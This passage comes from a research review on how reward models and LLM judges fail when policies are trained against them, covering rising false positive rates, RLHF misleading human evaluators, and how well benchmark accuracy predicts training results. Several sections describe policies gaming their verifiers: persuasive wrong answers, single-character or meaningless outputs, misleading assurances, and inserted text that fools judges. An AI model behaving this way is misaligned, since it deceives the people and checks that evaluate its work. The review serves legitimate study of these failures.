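| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 55% | 99% | 47% |

Before training, the smaller policy's accuracy on the held-out questions was 33% and the larger policy's was 61%.

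The FPR rose by at least 30 percentage points in every pairing. In the pairing with the lowest starting FPR, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge rejected 84 of every 100 wrong answers from the smaller policy at the start of training and 53 of every 100 late in training.

The error rate could have risen because the policies learned to answer the easy questions, leaving only those on which judges err most. To check this, Wang examined 324 questions that both policies had got wrong in every initial sample. The three Qwen2.5 judges were fooled about as much on these questions as on the full set.

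Training also changes how a policy samples. At first, its random draws often differ from its greedy answer, the one it assigns the highest probability, and the careless slips in those draws may be easy to catch. In the pairings that Wang checked, training mostly made random draws resemble the greedy answers, and so did training on the gold label. Part of the rise in FPR could therefore come from there being fewer careless slips to catch. But the judges also accepted more of the greedy answers. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the smaller policy, acceptance of greedy answers rose from 57% to 91% while their accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. After training, the judge must therefore have accepted at least 66 of every 75 wrong answers (88%). Before training, it accepted at most 57 of every 67 (85%), and probably far fewer, because many of the answers it accepted were correct.

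The wrong answers that the judges accepted were ordinary wrong solutions. In 127 of the 220 that Wang had read and classified, the first error was a wrong plan, such as a missing step. In 54 it was an arithmetic slip, and in 28 a misread quantity. The answers contained no stock phrases like those that Zhao and colleagues' policy produced. Padding did not help, since accepted wrong answers were at most slightly longer than rejected ones.

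The correct answer to one question, the population of Sun City, is 12,000. Before training, the smaller policy answered 14,500 in one sample, and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored this 0.32, just above its threshold of 0.24. At step 22, the policy miscalculated 3 × 2000 − 500 as 550 and answered 1,550, which the judge scored 0.68.

### Accuracy, labels and thresholds

The policies won more approval from the judges without becoming more accurate. Average held-out accuracy rose by no more than 3.7 points at any checkpoint in any pairing, although single runs gained up to 8.5 points. Accuracy ended where it started under the strongest judge and fell under weaker judges.

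When the gold label was the reward, only the larger policy detectably improved. The larger policy's failure to improve under the judges was therefore due to their verdicts. The smaller policy didn't detectably improve even with the gold label, so its flat accuracy under the strongest judge is not evidence against that judge. Its falls to 9% and 2% are evidence against the judges used in those runs, because its accuracy ended at 32% with the gold label.

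Some answers were marked wrong but were right, because the program that extracted final answers misread solutions ending with a phrase like "240 oysters in 2 hours". A check of 300 accepted answers that had been marked wrong, taken from the pairings most at risk, found 17 such mistakes, 12 of them in the pairing of the larger policy with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge. Correcting them lowers that pairing's late FPR from 54% to about 50% and hardly changes the others.

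The results cover one task, one prompt and two to four runs per pairing. Wang is the only author, and Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the paper under his direction. He checked the results, but nobody appears to have repeated the experiment yet. The increases are so large and consistent that chance is an unlikely explanation, but much larger policies, or judges that reason before answering, might give different figures.

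The figures also depend on the threshold. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) trained models against several judges that had no reference answers. At the default threshold, the models adopted 7 to 19 wrong answers that the judges rewarded per 100 training questions. A much stricter threshold cut this to about one, but the models then withheld 20 to 44 correct answers they could have given per 100 new questions.

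### Judge quality and the capability gap

Within each family, the larger judge was fooled less often, but size was a poor predictor across families. With the smaller policy, the late FPR was 47% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 76% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and 89% for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 judge. Among these three, judges with a higher starting AUC had a lower late FPR, consistent with the correlation reported earlier, but their AUCs differed by less than 0.06.

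A rival explanation is that the capability gap between judge and policy matters more than the judge's own quality. On this view, a judge far ahead of its policy should hold out longer. Wang measured the gap as the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. Two comparisons, chosen before most of the runs, set a pairing with a larger gap against one with a smaller gap and a better judge:

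| Policy and judge | Capability gap | Steps until the FPR was halfway from its start to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B with Qwen2.5-3B | 2.40 | 26 |
| 1.5B with Qwen2.5-7B | 1.49 | 90 |
| 0.5B with Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.76 | 19 |
| 1.5B with Qwen2.5-3B | 0.99 | 37 |

In both comparisons, the pairing with the larger gap reached the halfway point sooner, which contradicts the rival explanation. But across all twelve pairings, the data do not distinguish between the two explanations. The number of steps until the FPR had risen 30% of the way had a rank correlation of 0.51 with AUC and 0.15 with the gap, and both intervals include zero. AUC and the gap are also related by definition, since for a given policy the gap depends only on the judge's AUC.

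The rival explanation is most plausible for judges weaker than the policy, but Wang tested only one judge smaller than the policy, Qwen3-0.6B. That judge was about as able as the policy, solving 58.5% of the held-out questions compared with the policy's 61%. It was fooled no sooner than the Qwen2.5 judge of the policy's size, which had a similar AUC.

### The gap between pass rate and accuracy

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied self-play, in which one model both answers questions and judges the answers. In each of two rounds, a Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K questions and judged them without a reference answer. DPO then trained the model to favour the accepted answers over the rejected ones. Zhou suppressed the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. On the 1,319 test questions, the share of the 4-billion-parameter model's answers that the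 judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy went from 21% to 20%.

A model that judges its own answers could have become more lenient during training, so Zhou also had the judge from before training score the new answers to a subset of 128 questions. Its FPR rose from 65% to 89% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 44% (the lowest of the three) to 93% (the highest) for the 8-billion one, and from 60% to 89% for the 14-billion one.

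The difference between pass rate and accuracy follows from the judge's TPR and FPR, since

pass rate = accuracy · TPR + (1 − accuracy) · FPR

The false negative rate (FNR), the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, is 1 − TPR. Substituting this and subtracting the accuracy from both sides gives

gap = (1 − accuracy) · FPR − accuracy · FNR

The gap between the judge's pass rate and the model's accuracy widens when wrong answers pass and narrows when correct answers fail. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 21%, and the judge had a false positive rate of 65% and a false negative rate of about 4% on its answers. The gap was therefore 0.79 × 65% − 0.21 × 4%, or about 51 percentage points. After training, it was 74 points.

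Since the FPR cannot exceed 1 and the FNR cannot be negative,

gap ≤ 1 − accuracy

A policy that is right 84% of the time writes 16 wrong answers in 100, so even a judge that accepted all of them could overrate the policy by only 16 points. Zhou compared the bound with the gap after self-play:

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest gap allowed | Gap after training | FPR after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
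| 4B, reasoning suppressed | 21% | 79 points | 74 points | 91% |
| 8B, reasoning suppressed | 32% | 68 points | 62 points | 93% |
| 4B, with reasoning | 84% | 16 points | 9 points | 54% |
| 4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 89% | 11 points | −4 points | not reported |

In the third setting, the judge accepted more than half of the wrong answers even though the gap was only 9 points. The gap measures how much the judge overrates the policy overall, so a small gap does not show that the judge can recognize errors. The negative gap on TruthfulQA means the judge wrongly rejected more answers than it wrongly accepted.

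Zhou calls the bound falsifiable, and the version in the table is, because it uses the policy's accuracy before training and can fail if training makes the policy worse. If accuracy were measured at the same time as the gap, the bound would only restate that a pass rate cannot exceed 100%. The table's version fails in Wang's runs. The smaller policy started at 33% accuracy, which put the bound at 67 points. After 150 steps against the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 judge, its accuracy was 2% and the judge accepted nearly all its answers, a gap of 98 points. The larger policy's starting accuracy put the bound at 39 points, but the gap reached 56 against the smallest Qwen2.5 judge. High accuracy therefore limits the gap only as long as training preserves it.

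### The same answers before other judges

A policy might learn quirks of its own judge that no other judge shares. Zhou did no further training but had four other judges score the 4-billion-parameter model's answers from before and after the original training. The table also gives J (TPR − FPR).

| Judge | FPR before and after | J before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% → 91% | 0.31 → 0.06 |
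| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 83% | 0.36 → 0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 0.38 → 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 0.27 → 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 0.21 → 0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% → 55% | 0.31 → 0.09 |

Adding J to the FPR gives the TPR. For the model itself, the TPR was about 96% both before and after training, so it had become no more likely to accept correct answers. The Llama judge's TPR fell from 75% to 65% while its FPR rose. A general rise in scores therefore cannot explain these results, although it explained much of the effect for some reward models described earlier.

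Errors transferred less in Wang's runs. Wrong answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen2.5 judge fooled the 3-billion-parameter Llama judge barely more often than usual. Answers that had fooled the two larger Qwen2.5 judges moved the Llama judge's FPR 7% to 36% of the way from its usual level to 100%. In Zhou's study, the Llama judge's FPR moved 17% of the way and the Gemma judge's moved 65%. The two studies therefore agree fairly well about Llama judges, and how much errors transfer seems to depend heavily on which judge scores the answers.

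To test whether the judge's verdicts caused the rise, Zhou kept the data and training method the same but rewarded exact matches with the correct answer. The gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than 1 point, and accuracy rose by 3 points. With the judge's verdicts as the reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points in the same comparison and accuracy stayed flat. This difference is the best evidence that the errors became more convincing because training rewarded convincing errors, not merely because the policy had trained for longer.

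When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the FPR rose from 54% to between 75% and 82% in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. The FPR of a Qwen3-4B judge not used in the training also rose on answers from two of the three affected runs, from 35% to 62% and 64%. It was 31% on the one unaffected run that this judge scored.

Zhou is also a sole author, and the training runs were short and mostly used grade-school maths. Suppressing the policy's reasoning matters more, because it left the policy wrong about four times in five on questions it could mostly solve when allowed to reason. The headline gap is therefore much larger than a developer would see in normal use. This objection applies less to the increase in the false positive rate, which also rose in Wang's experiments, where the policies wrote out their solutions. Zhou also found that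 the same judge rejected nearly all of these wrong answers if it had to write down its own answer first.

### Reference answers, tests and rubrics

Neither Wang nor Zhou trained against a judge that could see the correct answer. Gupta and Joshi treat it as a hypothesis that the error rate of a verifier with a reference answer rises during training. The support for this comes mainly from the experiments with stronger generators described earlier, which involved no optimization. Zhao and colleagues' judge had the correct answers and was still fooled, but this was a single run.

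Test suites may behave differently. According to Gupta and Joshi, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trained a policy on basic Python tasks with incomplete tests, and the amount of wrong code that passed did not grow over 800 steps. In another study they cite, a judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. The share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge, but showed no such trend with a strong one. This share is one of the few other error measurements taken while a policy was training, but it is not an FPR, because it counts errors among accepted criteria rather than acceptances among unmet ones.

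### Human evaluators

The same comparison exists for people, and it came first. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a policy trains on a reward model fitted to human judgements. They asked people to judge a model's answers before and after such training. (This is a different group from the Wen and colleagues who tested the Gaussian noise model.)

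In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to test a program. The evaluators did not know which version of the model had produced each output. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both versions got wrong, so harder questions cannot explain the change.

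| Task and training reward | FPR before | FPR after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model fitted to judgements of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model fitted to general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The policies' accuracy barely changed with training. They had learned from reward models or tests rather than from the human evaluators, but the errors of those verifiers carried over to people. After training, the policies invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. Evaluators had not become careless, since they spent slightly longer on the programs than before (558 seconds instead of 540). When the researchers used the gold label as the reward, the policies' wrong answers misled people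 far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on this work and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The training code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's assessment, about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model never saw the story. In their reproduction, the trained policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time. The original authors replied that limited information was realistic, because people who supervise models also lack time to read everything, but their paper had not mentioned this limit.

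Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full stories. They also switched to a newer policy and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer policy, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy could not learn to answer correctly, but it does not fully explain the original decline. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming experiment, in which the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

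The objection concerns how the policies came to mislead people, not whether the evaluators accepted more wrong answers from them. Because the stories were cut, the policy could do little to raise its reward except make wrong answers more persuasive, much as when reasoning was suppressed in Zhou's experiments. The corrected policy was still wrong 28% of the time. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so it is unknown whether people would accept these errors more readily than the errors from before training.

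## How well static accuracy predicts the result of optimization

Training a policy against every available verifier would cost too much, so developers usually choose a verifier by its score on a benchmark of ordinary outputs. That score can be a poor estimate of the error rate after training and still rank the verifiers correctly, as the starting AUC roughly did for Wang's judges. Other studies that compared benchmark scores with optimization results for many more verifiers reached different conclusions about how reliable this ranking is.

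### Correlations across many verifiers

Wen and colleagues measured this link with the same ten reward models that they used to test the Gaussian noise model, which gave nine proxies for each gold model and 90 pairings in all. The proxy's accuracy was its rate of agreement with the gold model on RewardBench, a widely used set of prompts with two answers each. The researchers then optimized one policy against the proxy and another against the gold model, with the same settings, and calculated

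share of gain = (gold score with the proxy − original gold score) / (gold score with the gold model − original gold score)

A perfect proxy gives 1, and a proxy that makes the outputs worse gives a negative number.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-1,280 and 0.61 for PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method. Proxies of similar accuracy still led to quite different results. Wen and colleagues also ranked the nine policies and averaged 1/rank for the one trained on the most accurate proxy. This average would be 1 if that policy always came first and 0.31 if the proxy were chosen at random. It was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO.

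These figures are not very stable. The main experiment, which used no KL penalty, gave a correlation of 0.61 for PPO. Another experiment, which varied the penalty, gave 0.48 with no penalty and 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05.

Test sets with more answers per prompt predicted the results slightly better. Going from two answers to five raised the correlation from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. Both gains are smaller than the typical variation between randomly drawn two-answer test sets, about 0.04. For a fixed total number of answers, more answers per prompt generally helped more than more prompts, especially in small test sets. But ranking five answers takes more comparisons than ranking two, and with a fixed budget of comparisons, extra answers still helped for best-of-n but made no significant difference for PPO.

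Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found a stronger link using a harder benchmark, in which the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four on most prompts. They used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks, on subjects including maths, programming and factual knowledge. The correlation between the reward models' benchmark scores and the quality of the answers they chose was 0.87.

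The link was much weaker when Malik and colleagues trained policies by PPO with 17 reward models. Low-scoring reward models gave worse policies, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 gave about equally good ones. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy had started from different models or trained on different prompts. In those cases, some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to improve the policy at all. They conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient. Because they took the best checkpoint from each run, a policy that improved and later declined was scored at its peak. Their results therefore can't show whether a benchmark score predicts the decline.

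*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used five verifiers that have a reference answer to train a 3-billion-parameter policy on maths problems. Their accuracy ranged from 61% to 95% on the paper's benchmark, where half of the answers are correct. The two best verifiers led to clear gains, while weak ones could leave the policy worse than before. Because the verifiers differed so much in accuracy, the result mainly shows that developers should avoid very poor ones.

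The ranking also depends on which answers the benchmark contains. Yan and colleagues built a harder version of the benchmark from answers on which five strong models had split three to two. Only 29% of those answers are correct, so a verifier that rejected everything would score 71%. On the main benchmark, a rule-based checker scored 67% and the language model Qwen3-4B scored 92%. On the harder version, the checker scored 76% and Qwen3-4B scored 72%.

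*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), however, reports that among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after training. One possible reason is that developers had been tuning their models to RewardBench. Malik and colleagues found some sign of this. Scores on the old and new benchmarks matched less well for other developers' models than for the models Malik and colleagues had trained themselves. Choosing or tuning verifiers by a benchmark score is itself optimization, and it can weaken the link between that score and the verifier's quality.

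*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares three benchmarks for reward models that have to reflect individual users' preferences. The ranking of reward models on its own benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results. For the two older benchmarks, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14.

### A fine-tuned verifier that failed in training

*Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that failed when used in training after it had been made more accurate, while the original version did not fail. Both versions were language models with 1.5 billion parameters that compared maths answers with a reference answer. They judged only the answers that a rule-based checker had already rejected. The checker almost never accepts a wrong answer but rejects some correct ones in unusual notation.

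On such answers, fine-tuning raised the model's TPR from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. Random guessing had a precision of 17%, so about 17% of the answers must have been correct. These figures imply an FPR of roughly 5% before and after fine-tuning. By these static measures, the fine-tuned model was better at recognizing correct answers and no worse at rejecting wrong ones.

Huang and colleagues then used each version, together with the rule-based checker, to train a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. GPT-4o provided the gold labels by grading answers to 1,000 training questions at each saved checkpoint. The reward stayed close to GPT-4o's grades with the original version, but rose sharply above them after about 450 iterations with the fine-tuned one. The policy's accuracy on maths benchmarks fell, and training eventually collapsed. Most of the outputs that the verifier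 wrongly accepted were a single character, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of meaningless text. As with the stock phrase described earlier, a static test on real attempts at the problems did not reveal that the verifier would accept such outputs.

The researchers also wrote 13 kinds of deceptive answer and submitted them to each verifier. In five of the six kinds for which they give main results, the fine-tuned version accepted more of them than the original. For example, it accepted 35% of answers that began with a misleading assurance, compared with 22%. But it accepted only 11% of the meaningless texts, compared with 21% for the original, although accepting such texts was the weakness the policy had exploited. This test therefore explains only part of what happened in training. One pair of verifiers is also weak evidence that fine-tuning itself caused the failure, because the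 random seed alone can matter a lot.

Higher accuracy did not always come with greater vulnerability. Two other verifiers, xVerify-3B and general-verifier, both had 90% precision on the static test. Across the same six kinds of deceptive answer, xVerify-3B accepted at most 1.1% of any one kind, while general-verifier accepted up to 28.5%. This may be because xVerify-3B gives its verdict without reasoning first, whereas general-verifier reasons at length.

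Better static scores did not lead to better policies either. General-verifier had a TPR of 86%, compared with 49% for the original version, but the best policies trained with each averaged around 58% accuracy. Training with the rule-based checker alone led to 55%. The policy trained with the fine-tuned version had also reached about 58% before the collapse, so a developer who stopped that run in time would have lost almost no accuracy.

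### Judges with nearly equal agreement

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges for open-ended requests, which have no reference answer. Their gold judge, the large open model gpt-oss-120b, rated each answer from 0 to 9, and they fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models as judges to predict these ratings. Some judges gave only a rating, while others reasoned first. Most of the reasoning judges were first trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, then trained with reinforcement learning.

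The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha to measure each judge's agreement with the gold judge on 738 ordinary answers, shown here on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. They then trained policies against each judge for up to 1,200 steps.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold scores after long training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, rating only | 87.8 | Low |
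| 14B, rating only, with written criteria | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, without imitation | 85.1 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, with imitation | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, with imitation | 89.3 | High |

Nearly all the policies approached the top score from their own judge. The two 4B judges differed by less than one point in agreement but led to opposite results under the gold judge. The judge with the highest agreement in the table led to low gold scores.

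Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from one of the policies with high gold scores and found that it consistently avoided the task and added text that misled both the training judge and the gold judge into approving. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to counter the trick did not help. The policy also beat a reference model about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a separate benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers.

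The gold score therefore no longer measures quality for these policies, and the experiment can't show that the reasoning judges trained better ones. It does show that agreement on ordinary answers poorly predicted the gold score after training, whether or not the gold judge was right. A likely explanation is that the judges that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning also acquired its weaknesses, so they overrated the same outputs. If so, the low gold scores in the table are more trustworthy than the high ones, because the gold judge still correctly rated those outputs as bad.

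### The top of the ranking

Pairwise accuracy gives every pair of answers the same weight. Suppose a verifier ranks 100 answers to one prompt, which form 4,950 pairs. If it puts the worst answer first and the other 99 in the right order, it gets only 99 pairs wrong and is 98% accurate, but choosing the highest-scoring answer returns the worst one. If it puts the best answer first and the rest in random order, its accuracy is about 51%, yet the same selection method returns the best answer.

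Wen and colleagues built test sets from answers of different ranks to see which pairs made accuracy most predictive of the result of optimization. For PPO, accuracy predicted the result best when the test compared very good answers with average ones. They attribute this to PPO's strong optimization, which moves the policy towards highly ranked answers. For best-of-n, accuracy predicted the result better when the test compared average answers with poor ones. The best-of-n finding is harder to explain, since best-of-1,280 returns only the proxy's top-ranked answer.

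They also built test sets entirely from answers by the model they were optimizing, but this did not consistently improve the prediction. The correlation was lower than with the original RewardBench answers for best-of-n (0.64 instead of 0.75) and slightly higher for PPO (0.65 instead of 0.61).

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. Suppose three answers have true qualities of 0, 0.5 and 1, and a reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Its pairwise accuracy is 100%. In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has one adjustable number that controls its probability, and a training step changes that number in proportion to

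P(y) · (score(y) − average score)

If the three answers are equally likely, training on the reward model changes the numbers for the best and worst answers only a fiftieth as much as training on the true qualities would, so the policy moves in the right direction but very slowly.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed this point into a theory in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They define reward variance as the variance of a reward model's scores over the policy's own answers to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise average quality by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of this variance. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

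A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy of the simple kind above, training with some perfectly accurate reward model takes arbitrarily long to improve the policy, while training with another that ranks almost every pair wrongly improves it quickly. The inaccurate model scores one good answer far above the rest and ranks the rest in the wrong order. With N possible answers, only the pairs that include the good answer can be in the right order, so the model's accuracy is at most 2/N. The proof assumes exact gradients, but real training has to estimate them from samples.

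Multiplying all the scores by 50 would solve the problem in the three-answer example, so Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. GRPO should also remove much of the problem because it divides by the standard deviation, but their main experiment used RLOO, which subtracts an average without dividing.

In that experiment, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models, using a larger reward model as the gold label.

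| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on an equal mix | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on other models' answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Accurate but flat | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers made the accurate but flat model by compressing the gold model's scores without changing their order. Training against it raised the gold score much more slowly than training against less accurate models did. Early in training, one of the proxies raised the gold score faster than the gold model itself.

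After one pass through the training data, reward variance correlated with the gain in gold score at 0.83, while accuracy on the policy's answers correlated at −0.28. An average of the two correlated best, at 0.94. The negative correlation comes from only a few reward models, one of them deliberately built to be accurate but have low reward variance, so it is not a general rule. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under the proxy reward models and could fall. A reward model that gives answers widely different scores speeds up training, but accuracy still determines whether the answers improve.

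Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model with small gaps between its scores does no harm, and a perfectly accurate one is always optimal for this method. This may partly explain why both Wen and colleagues and Malik and colleagues found that benchmark scores predicted best-of-n results better than they predicted training results.

A reward model can also give similar scores to one policy's outputs and widely varying scores to another's. Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65 to 91. The best reward model differed from policy to policy, so no single ranking of the reward models could have been right for every policy.

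### Choosing between verifiers and predicting error rates

A correlation across many verifiers supports a choice between two of them only if their scores are far enough apart. Suppose benchmark scores and results are jointly normal with correlation r, and two verifiers' scores differ by g standard deviations. The probability that the higher-scoring one gives the better result is

Φ( r · g / √(2(1 − r²)) )

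where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below a certain value. The table uses the correlation of 0.87 that Malik and colleagues found for best-of-16 and the 0.64 that Wen and colleagues found for PPO. (The 0.61 above is the rank correlation from the same experiment.)

| Difference in benchmark score | Higher scorer is better, r = 0.87 | Higher scorer is better, r = 0.64 |
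|---|---|---|
| 0.25 standard deviations | 62% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 62% |
| 1 | 89% | 72% |
| 2 | 99% | 88% |

A benchmark can therefore rule out poor verifiers, but when two verifiers score almost the same, it predicts which is better for training only slightly more often than chance. These percentages may be too high for the best verifiers, given the negative correlation among top models on RewardBench.

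Benchmark scores seem to predict the result of optimization better when verifiers differ mainly in size. Liu and colleagues found that, among judges that gave only a rating, larger ones delayed the decline in gold score and raised its peak. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy correlated much more strongly with the result of optimization among reward models of different sizes trained on the same data than among reward models trained on different amounts of data. They suggest that accuracies in the second group may have been too similar to distinguish the models. Another possible explanation is that different training data changes the kinds of errors a verifier makes, as fine-tuning may have done in the work of Huang and colleagues.

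We can't estimate an error rate from any of these correlations. If optimization doubled every verifier's FPR, the ranking and the correlation would stay the same. In Wang's runs, the judge with the lowest FPR at the start still had the lowest late in training, but its rate had roughly tripled. A benchmark's FPR is a reasonable forecast of the FPR only in the first batch of training, and only if the test answers resemble the policy's own.

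## Whether quality declines gradually or collapses in practice

A developer who can't forecast a verifier's error rate could still use it safely if quality declined slowly, because regular checks against gold labels would show the decline in time to stop training. Researchers disagree about whether quality usually declines slowly.

Plesner and colleagues' *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* takes the optimistic view. Besides the programming experiments described earlier, they trained a policy on GPQA's science questions and inverted all the verdicts for a group 30% of the time. The policy's best score was 60.3%, compared with 60.0% after clean training and 54.0% before training, although each setting had only one run. Gupta and Joshi cite a stronger claim from a survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal, that training on checkable rewards effectively eliminates reward hacking because a policy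 can't trick a compiler or a proof checker.

Nathan Lambert takes the opposite view in *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course: "Optimizing a proxy hard enough always breaks it." If so, a low average error rate offers little protection, because optimization eventually finds the errors that raise the score most.

Both claims could be true. Plesner and colleagues trained for only a few hundred steps and note that their artificial errors do not model a verifier's persistent blind spots, while Lambert's claim is not limited to a particular amount of optimization. Developers need to know whether quality collapses within a normal training run, and whether the collapse is visible when it happens.

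### A leaky test suite that did little damage

Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* studies errors already present in a widely used test suite. MBPP, a collection of basic Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and these accept some wrong programs. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per task.

Zhang trained one set of policies on the original, leaky tests and another on the extra tests alone. Both sets started from a Qwen programming model with 1.5 billion parameters and were otherwise trained identically, with the same 250 tasks, five random seeds and 400 steps of GRPO without a KL penalty. Zhang preregistered two conditions for a benign result. The policies trained on the leaky tests had to score less than 1.5 percentage points below the others on new tasks, at 95% confidence, and the share of false positives among their rewarded programs could not rise.

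The policies trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training than the other policies. On 292 new tasks scored with the extra tests, they trailed the other policies by 0.20 points, with an upper bound of 0.75 on the gap. The share of false positives did not rise either, so the leak met the criterion. In two other model families, with 1 billion and 1.3 billion parameters, the upper bound on the gap was also below 1.5 points.

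That bound is less reassuring because the gains from training were also small. Both sets of policies improved by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval tasks, or about 2 points overall. A loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of that gain.

About 7% of the rewards went to wrong programs, fewer than the extra tests suggested. About 15% of the rewarded programs failed those tests, but the tests contain mistakes too. Zhang classified all 2,821 rewarded programs recorded for the Qwen model that failed the extra tests, using written rules for defective tests, invalid inputs and timeouts. About 48% of them were actually wrong (95% interval 36% to 61%).

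A small check on ordinary outputs before training predicted which tasks would have high rates of false positives under optimization. For each task, Zhang drew 16 programs from the untrained model and calculated what share of those passing the original tests failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives among the task's rewarded programs during training. On the 77 training tasks that the check flagged, 46% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2% on the other 173.

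They were a good guide because training hardly changed the errors. If the policies had learned to exploit the tests, false positives would have made up a growing share of the rewarded programs, but the share was at its long-run level from the first steps. In a registered follow-up, Zhang trained the other two models for 800 steps in 12 new runs and found no growth in the share of groups where every accepted program was a false positive. This result is less certain for the Llama model than for the DeepSeek model, because the follow-up had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points in the Llama model.

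The untrained models made the same mistakes. In 9 of the 11 persistent leaks Zhang examined, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as among the trained models'. In the largest leak, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different, so the policy had not settled on one program that passed. Zhang concludes that training selected errors the models already made and did not teach them new ones, but labels this part of the analysis exploratory.

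The experiment used small models and short tasks, and the follow-up reused the same 250 training tasks. The result might differ with a stronger policy, or with longer tasks that offer more ways to pass without solving them.

### Runs that collapsed or stalled

A pass/fail judge produced a much worse result in the experiment by Li, Wu and Liu described earlier, where five of ten runs collapsed. Gupta and Joshi report that 88% of the judge's false positives were empty outputs. The ten runs had a mean of 655 false positives but a median of 168, because some runs had far more than others. Averaging such runs could suggest a moderate decline, although half of them collapsed and half did not.

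With five collapses in ten runs, the 95% interval for the true collapse rate is about 19% to 81%. If the rate is 50%, a developer who trains twice has a one-in-four chance of seeing no collapse.

Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, can also fail badly. To get one reward for the whole solution, a developer can take the lowest step score or multiply the scores together. In *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026), policies trained on such a combined score raised it, but their share of correct answers stayed flat. Gupta and Joshi report that the accuracy of a policy with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 71% to 31% on GSM8K.

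The process reward model's scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on harder problem sets, where many correct solutions got low scores. Multiplying the step scores can also add a bias, because a solution with ten steps rated 0.95 each scores 0.60, while one with two such steps scores 0.90. A policy can therefore raise its reward by writing fewer steps.

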